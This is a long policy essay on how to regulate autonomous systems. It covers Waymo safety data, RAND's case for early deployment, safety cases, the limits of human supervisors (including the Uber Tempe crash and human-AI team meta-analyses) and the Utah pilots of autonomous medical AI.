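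Critics also complain that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an ageing human-driven fleet. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their suspicion that the figures mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. But Waymo says that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it could explain a reduction of perhaps only one eighth. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars of all ages, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021.

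Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and there were also 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

A better objection is that the data cover a limited range of roads. IIHS had no driverless freeway miles to study, although freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeway driving for both its cars and human drivers, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The result can still be right for the streets it covers, but it gives very little information about other roads.

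The comparison is also with all human drivers, and Britain's standard is higher. Waymo cannot compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if removing drunk, tired and distracted drivers halved the human rate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers. That comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have avoided any particular crash, such as one in a construction zone.

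For a regulator, the most important objection to relying on a driving record is that a robotaxi's software, unlike a human driver, can change from one week to the next. Waymo pools 271 million miles driven by many software versions because each version alone has driven too little for a reliable result. Koopman points out that any update could introduce a serious fault, so a good record does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

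Finally, a rate per mile doesn't account for how many miles people travel. Waymo says that driving would have to increase by more than 80% for its service to cause more crashes overall. The threshold is actually much higher. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace to cause more injury crashes. But Koopman is right that some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, and because those trips replace no car journey, they add some risk however safe the robotaxi is.

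### The argument for early permission

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that more people would die if the law waited for driverless cars to become much safer before allowing them. They compared a policy that admits cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, the model calculates the lives saved each year by multiplying the deaths expected without driverless cars by the share of miles that driverless cars drive and by how much safer they are. With 35,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive a fifth of the miles save 700 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and drive four fifths of the miles save about 25,000. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes in later years, and the case for early permission is that it makes those larger savings happen sooner.

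RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles after 30 years, saving 580,000. Early permission saved more lives in every scenario over the long term and, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), in nearly all of them over the short term.

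That unanimity is less impressive than it sounds. The cars are better than people from the first day, so early permission starts saving lives at once, and waiting can win only if it produces better cars or faster adoption later. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that the model does not predict how fast cars will improve or spread. The user supplies those assumptions and the model works out the deaths. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.)

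Waymo's experience casts doubt on one of the main assumptions, that cars need widespread use to improve. Its cars reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. A small fleet in chosen cities, supported by simulation, seems to have been enough, at least for those cities. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, which a law demanding near-perfection first would not have allowed.

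The other main assumption is that adoption is slow. In the two scenarios, the cars become nearly perfect at most five years apart, so most of the difference in lives saved comes from adoption starting earlier. RAND assumed that consumers would buy the new cars over several decades. Robotaxi companies can expand faster because nobody has to replace a car to ride in one, and if adoption is quicker, a delay leads to fewer additional deaths.

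The assumption that cars will become 90% safer looked optimistic for a while. In 2020, IIHS estimated that perceiving better than human drivers and never being incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* said that to prevent the rest, developers would have to program cars to put safety first. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, and they have already reduced injuries by much more than a third.

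For a car with a record like Waymo's, the choice between allowing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting for ones that are 90% safer is out of date. On the company's figures, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes for every 100 million miles they drive in place of average drivers. A city with similar streets that keeps them out should have a reason that justifies the additional injuries. The RAND argument gives much less support to a company with no record, because it depends on the car already being safer than human drivers, which such a company has yet to show.

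### Public trust and consent

RAND's researchers acknowledged that early failures could turn people against the technology. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves's fear that it might "get put on ice for 20 years". The second scenario involves a delay of the same length, so a backlash would do about as much harm as the strict policy that early deployment was supposed to improve on. It would do more if companies stopped developing the cars in the meantime, which is likely if they had no prospect of selling them. For this reason the full RAND report favoured a safety standard between barely better than average and nearly perfect.

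Requiring a higher average level of safety may do little to prevent a public backlash. Koopman thinks people will be less forgiving if a robotaxi hits a child on a sledge because it was never trained on sledges than if it has a crash that any driver might have had. If he is right, a regulator worried about public trust should look hardest for failures that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

Jonathan Adkins, the head of the association of American state highway safety offices, has complained that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the human record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). His complaint is mostly fair, but there is a good reason for part of the double standard. Kalra compared early driverless cars to teenagers, whom the law lets drive so that they can learn. But a teenager's inexperience is limited to one driver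 and soon passes, while a fault in Waymo's software would be in all of its roughly 4,000 cars at once.

Unlike passengers, pedestrians do not consent to the risks of a robotaxi. Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without asking, so the lack of consent cannot by itself justify a ban, but it matters when robotaxis put pedestrians at greater risk than human drivers do. An average safety improvement of 10% could conceal such an increase if passengers became much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe. The figures for Waymo instead show 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists.

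The objection is much stronger against allowing cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers so that they improve sooner, an idea that RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered. Bystanders would then face more danger than before so that others could benefit later. Medical researchers may not impose such a risk on patients without their consent, and it is hard to see why a car company should have more freedom. Requiring that no identifiable group be made substantially worse off would rule out this idea but still allow a car that was modestly safer for everyone.

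### Building a safety case

A car with new software, or one about to enter a new city, has no relevant mileage, so its developer has to rely on a safety case. A safety case consists of claims about the car, evidence from test results and other data, and arguments explaining why the evidence supports the claims.

The top-level claim is usually that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. This is too broad to test directly, so the developer divides it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes two branches, one with limits on the car's overall risk and the other with limits for particular scenarios. In both, the developer agrees the limits with the people concerned, shows that the car meets them, and then uses data from the road to check that it still does.

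Here is how one scenario might look, with invented figures. Another driver runs a red light and is about to hit the car.

| Part | Content | How a critic might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Such drivers will cause the car at most one injury crash per 5 million miles | The limit is too generous |
| Evidence from road logs | The car meets one every 20,000 miles | The logs come from a different city |
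| Evidence from simulation | It fails to avoid 1 in 100 | Simulated drivers behave too predictably |
| Evidence from crash records | 1 in 5 of these collisions injures someone | The vehicles in the records are unlike this one |
| Argument | Multiplying the three gives one injury crash per 10 million miles, half the limit | The car may avoid the collision by swerving into a cyclist |

If a challenge to the road logs shows that red-light runners are three times as common in the new city, the risk rises to one injury crash per 3.3 million miles and the claim fails. A crash rate from the old city would not have revealed this. The developer can then improve the software or keep the car away from the worst junctions.

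The developer repeats the exercise for every scenario it can think of and adds up the risks. It must also argue that the scenarios nobody thought of will not push the total over the limit. This is the weakest part of any safety case because it requires evidence about things nobody has identified. The developer can argue that its test cars now drive very long distances without meeting anything new, but that argument works only for places similar to those where they drove.

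Waymo separates the two methods in much the same way. It uses its safety case to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. Its engineers can, for instance, compare the software's response to a traffic conflict with that of a sober driver who is watching the danger. This comparison is much closer to Britain's standard than any crash rate available today.

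The developer who writes the safety case also wants to sell rides, and even a long, well-organised case can rest on a bad assumption that nobody questioned. Mileage in real traffic is the best protection against this, because the crash rate there does not depend on the developer's assumptions. If the developer estimates one crash per 10 million miles in the safety case, and the cars crash three times in the first 5 million, some claim in the case is false, and the developer has to find out which one before relying on the others.

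## Does requiring a human supervisor make a capable system safer?

A developer that cannot yet show its car is safe usually puts someone in the driver's seat to watch it. Lawmakers have applied the same idea more widely; the EU, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI. A supervisor helps by noticing and correcting the machine's mistakes in time, but can do harm by overriding it when it is right.

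Suppose the machine gets a share p of cases wrong. The supervisor corrects a share c of those errors and spoils a share w of the machine's correct decisions. The share of wrong outcomes then becomes:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

Supervision reduces errors only if pc is greater than (1 − p)w, where p is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and w is the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly changes. If the machine errs in 20% of cases and the supervisor corrects half of those errors, supervision reduces errors as long as the supervisor wrongly changes less than 12.5% of the correct decisions. If the machine errs in 1% of cases and the supervisor still corrects half, the limit falls to about 0.5%. Supervisors therefore need to be more careful as machines improve, but most of the evidence suggests that they become less careful.

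The formula counts every mistake equally. If a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a mistaken override, the limit for the second machine rises from 0.5% to about 50%. A very accurate machine may still be worth supervising if its rare errors are disastrous and the supervisor catches them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People stop paying attention when nothing happens. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on this effect, which psychologists call automation complacency. It has appeared in air traffic control, plane crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The board considered how well people monitor automation for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

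Waymo's record suggests how dull a supervisor's job could become. By the company's figures, its cars are involved in about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. Someone who sat in one for 40 hours a week, at an average of 25 miles per hour, would wait about 28 years for an injury crash. Even then, they might be unable to prevent it, because the figure includes crashes that other drivers caused. Smaller mistakes would happen more often, but still far apart.

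Supervisors also lose the skills they need to take over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses that pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pushing the nose down to end a stall is basic flying knowledge. The pilots had more than four minutes, but they never recovered the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

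Lack of practice was only part of the problem. The stall warning stopped when the angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. Elish also points out that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the crash is an argument for keeping pilots in practice and designing better warnings, not for removing autopilots.

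### The death in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a human supervisor in a self-driving car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted to test its driving software was going about 45 miles per hour when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. After that second a crash was unavoidable,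 and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before the impact, which killed the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, which would probably have been enough.

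The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but they also found fault with Uber. Five months earlier, the company had removed the second operator from its cars, which left one person to watch the road and log events on a tablet. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

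In this case, having a supervisor made the machine itself less safe. Uber accepted a car that would not brake in some emergencies because a person was supposed to do it. A law that requires a supervisor can encourage developers to do the same unless it also forbids them to weaken the machine's own protections.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's braking switched on and two operators in each car. A new camera alerted the operator in the driver's seat and a supervisor whenever that operator looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat. One crash is not enough to estimate how often supervision fails. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators may well have prevented other crashes on it.

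### How long does it take to take over?

Even a willing supervisor needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. In a typical study, the car drives itself until a warning sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already practised once.

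In those studies, the average time to a driver's first deliberate input ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025). The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. At 110 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 2.72 seconds, which is only the time until that first input.

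The average is a poor guide for a regulator because some drivers take far longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver one standard deviation slower needed more than six seconds. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds and that ten is adequate. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, but this still needs testing.

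To give ten seconds' warning at 110 km/h, a car has to recognise about 300 metres ahead that the driver will need to take over. It may be able to do that when the motorway is about to end, but not when the problem is an error it has not detected. The Uber software did not predict the collision in time to request a takeover. Some cars on the road give much less than ten seconds' warning even for simpler problems. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that, in tests of two real vehicles, the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

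A large new set of recordings from ordinary roads offers more favourable evidence about drivers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars, which require the driver to keep watching the road. They studied 6,206 of these, excluding those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the studied takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system switched off. So these drivers were often acting on their own judgement, though the finding is weaker than it looks, because the typical lead was 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is often what switches the system off.

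The danger could continue after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. About three quarters of these conflicts resolved within five seconds. The recordings include only cases where the driver took over, so they don't show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't.

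Some people are also better than others at taking over from an automated car. *Highly automated driving*, a study from 2025, found that working memory mattered most for a successful takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A driving test measures none of these directly, and nobody screens the owners of level 3 cars for their ability to supervise them.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

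Someone who reviews a loan application or a medical image has more time than a driver. To test whether this kind of oversight works, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

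Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
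|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the formula above, people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones on the hotel reviews and corrected at least 63% of its errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a supervisor is most useful on tasks they do better than the machine, which are also the tasks where there is the least reason to let it work alone.

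Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reached the same conclusion for newer systems in a much larger update. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them different from the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

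The update revises the earlier findings, reporting better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had used that design. This is a correlation, and the studies may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a law could do more good by giving a person a distinct job than by having them check everything the machine does.

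Neither analysis settles whether a dangerous system needs a supervisor. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the system advised a person who made the final decision, which is a different task from supervising a system in case of a rare failure. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

The losses have at least two causes, since people sometimes ignore good advice and sometimes defer to bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI were less careful when reading CVs, and performed worse, than those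 given a deliberately imperfect one.

A second check loses most of its value when the human reviewer defers to the machine. If a machine and a person each miss one error in ten, and miss them independently, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the person goes along with the machine, nearly one in ten still does. Having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer should help, but it means doing the work twice.

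### Blame and false reassurance

Elish argues that a supervisor can end up protecting the machine's reputation instead of the public. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology and the company behind it still appear sound.

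At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, so they had relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Early headlines still blamed human error. In aviation, an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

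The Tempe crash partly fits the argument. Within days, before investigators had reported on the disabled brakes or the missing second operator, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. But the operator could have done something, since she had time to react and was looking at her phone. She and Uber were both responsible, and the danger is that blaming her distracts attention from Uber's part. London's first robotaxis raise the same concern, because the law holds the driver responsible even though the software does most of the driving. Elish accepts that the operator is not always blamed. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

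*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The second is that, because the policies assume they can, an agency may adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. When the algorithm causes harm, front-line staff take the blame instead of the officials who bought it or the company that sold it.

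Green proposes institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. This process is demanding and could delay useful systems as well as bad ones. But the requirement for evidence is hard to dispute, because a regulator would not accept a brake on the assurance that brakes generally work, and has no better reason to accept a human supervisor on a similar assurance.

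### What a supervisor needs

People do catch machines' errors in some settings, as the bird experiment shows. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* includes a contrary case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When the tool produced erroneous scores, staff overrode many of them. They could consider the report itself as well as the score.

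Successful supervision seems to depend on four conditions, and a regulator can check each of them.

| Condition | How it goes wrong | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A car asks for help half a second before it leaves its lane | Whether slow responders can act within the warning period |
| Authority | A clerk signs whatever the computer produces | How often staff overrule the machine, and whether managers penalise them for it |
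| Information | A control room has no gauge for the water level that matters | Whether supervisors notice errors planted as a test |
| Low workload | One operator has to watch the road and log events | Cases per hour, length of shifts and where supervisors are looking |

Workload is the easiest condition to neglect, because cutting staff saves money immediately. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Having too little to do is also a problem, because supervisors become less attentive during long hours in a car that never needs help. Planting errors would address both problems, since it would give supervisors something to find and show the operator how much they miss. For cars on public roads, the operator would have to plant the errors in a simulator.

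### No human, a remote human or one on the spot?

The law should not rely on a person to catch failures that unfold within two or three seconds, unless that person is already watching and the system's operator can prove it. If the machine can stop itself safely and has a good record unsupervised, as Waymo's cars have on city streets, a standby driver is hard to justify. Anyone who wants to require one should have to show what the supervisor would catch, although the record does not prove that a supervisor would make the cars worse. An independent emergency brake costs less than a driver's wages and cannot be distracted.

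Remote staff can help with decisions that can wait. Once a car has stopped safely, they can judge whether the object ahead is an empty bag, or whether the car may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and a few seconds' delay does no harm. The law has to ensure that they respond quickly enough to keep the car from blocking an ambulance, which limits how many vehicles each person can look after. Remote staff should not serve as emergency drivers, because they would need as long as anyone else to understand the situation, and the connection would add further delay.

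Having a human present makes sense while a system is unproven, when stopping would be dangerous, or when the job includes physical tasks, such as helping a passenger in a wheelchair. It also makes sense for decisions where the person has time to think and has information the machine lacks. For road tests, Uber's arrangements after the crash are a reasonable minimum.

Level 3 cars are the most awkward case, because they depend on owners who are allowed to stop watching the road. The law can require manufacturers to design for drivers who are slow to respond and to make the car stop safely if nobody takes over, although a car that could always stop safely by itself would be level 4.

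## Why do clinics, cockpits and ships still need a qualified person?

Most adults can get a driving licence, but doctors, airline captains and ships' masters need years of training. Their licences certify skill and also identify a person who owes duties to patients, passengers or crew, and whom an authority can suspend for neglecting them. Matching that skill would not by itself make software responsible for those duties. Medicine has gone furthest in testing whether the law can do without the licence holder.

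### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of IDx-DR. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes it as the first device to use AI to detect a medical condition autonomously.

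A member of clinic staff photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures, which no clinician has to read. The software checks that the pictures are good enough and looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software then recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months.

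*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff at the sites took the photographs after four hours of training. The team had ties to IDx, the manufacturer, but a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference diagnoses, using better images taken by expert photographers. Both methods produced a usable result for 819 patients.

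| Reference diagnosis | Software said "refer" | Software said "rescreen in 12 months" |
|---|---|---|
| Disease that needs a specialist (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No such disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) was 90.7%. The targets, which the team had discussed with the FDA, were 85% and 82.5%.

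Working alone, the software missed one case in eight, but it caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Without the software, many of these patients would not be examined at all.

The missing results are a bigger worry. Forty patients had no complete reference diagnosis, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software rejected the photographs of another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. A rejected photograph doesn't show that an eye is healthy, so a clinic has to send these patients to a specialist.

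A specialist examining the same retinas might also have noticed other diseases. The software did not flag six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had it. The FDA permits the software to detect only one disease, in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it, which amounts to a narrow operational design domain that excludes glaucoma.

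Clinics have made little use of the permission. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, although doctors have had a billing code for it since 2021. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* records a rise in screening among young patients from 49% to 95% where clinics offered it. The FDA cleared a competing system in 2020, so the law has not been the main obstacle since then. Money may be one obstacle. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Medicare, the federal insurance programme, has proposed a new payment category for clinical software, including retinal screening, from 2027.

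### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that method or to one with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

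In a mammography trial with about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 women against 93, a difference small enough to be chance. The result met the trial's aim of showing that the AI method was no worse on this measure.

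Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those and the interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. The reported sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So radiologists with AI found some 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Later screening would presumably have found some of the others, and some might never have harmed anyone.

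The trial removed the second radiologist from most readings but kept one in all of them, so it doesn't show that a hospital could do without radiologists. Because the AI never read alone in any group, the trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist was correcting serious mistakes by the AI, adding nothing or occasionally overruling it when it was right. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that breast imagers achieve the benefit "with the support from AI".

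A trial of removing radiologists might let the AI clear the lowest-scoring scans alone while radiologists read the rest. It would have to be very large, because interval cancers are rare and should be rarer still among the women with the lowest scores. The eye-disease trial was a much better basis for autonomy because it compared the software's own answers with an independent diagnosis.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

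In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. The state has a regulatory sandbox, in which officials agree not to enforce particular rules against a company while it tests a product. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their health, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for the original prescription. It can then renew the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the patient to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that each renewal costs $4 and that the software can renew 190 common medicines.

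The first phase of the pilot requires a doctor to approve each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, although early headlines described renewals without a doctor. In July the company expected to switch to automatic renewals soon, but according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), doctors were still approving every renewal in October. The agreement includes plans for full autonomy, but nobody has yet allowed it.

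Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 66 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other six or seven. A second doctor reviewed those and thought renewal appropriate for all but about two. Of the 28 referrals, doctors thought 19 justified and nine overcautious.

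Doctronic can quote either 91% or 97% agreement, but the higher figure is biased in Doctronic's favor. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 66 renewals the first doctors approved, they would probably have questioned some. The doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

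Agreement between the doctors and the AI also cannot reveal the most dangerous kind of error, the kind caused by missing information, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the doctor would approve a blood thinner without knowing about the ulcer either. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, gives this example in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Access to the patient's full medical record would help, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require it. The memorandum compared the information available to the AI with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions, which is a fair comparison because many doctors do not see the full record either.

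After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors were checking everything. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

The original plan would have revealed little about rare errors. Becker's Hospital Review says that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while Healthesystems says the first 250 patients. Even under the stricter version, 250 renewals without a serious mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that such mistakes happen in fewer than about 1.2% of cases, by the formula RAND applied to miles driven without a death. At that rate, a busy service could harm many people.

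Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a comparison with 500 telehealth consultations, in which its diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time, but renewing a medicine is a different task from diagnosis. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first. It is hard to see why it did not, since Doctronic could have run its software on old renewal requests and compared its answers with what happened to the patients.

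The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot programme, which the board had learned about only after the system was live. It argued that each prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Utah refused, but later set up a joint working group with the board and took several medicines off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

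### First prescriptions for acne

Utah announced three more pilot programs on 5 October 2026. One company will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems and another will renew prescriptions. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its app is allowed to issue a first prescription, though only for creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The app scores photographs of the face taken from five angles and chooses a treatment from a restricted list.

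According to Holland & Knight, human supervision of Nolla is meant to shrink in phases. At first, two physicians review every prescription before it goes out. In the second phase, the AI sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacist, and physicians review all of them afterwards. By the final phase, they may review as few as 10%. To advance, Nolla must agree with its physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case in which a patient should not have the drug.

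This is a better design than Doctronic's because the company knows in advance what it has to achieve. But the outcome still depends heavily on how the measure is defined, since Doctronic would fail a 95% test with its 91% figure and pass with its 97% figure. Acne creams are also a sensible place to start, because a mistake with one will usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner.

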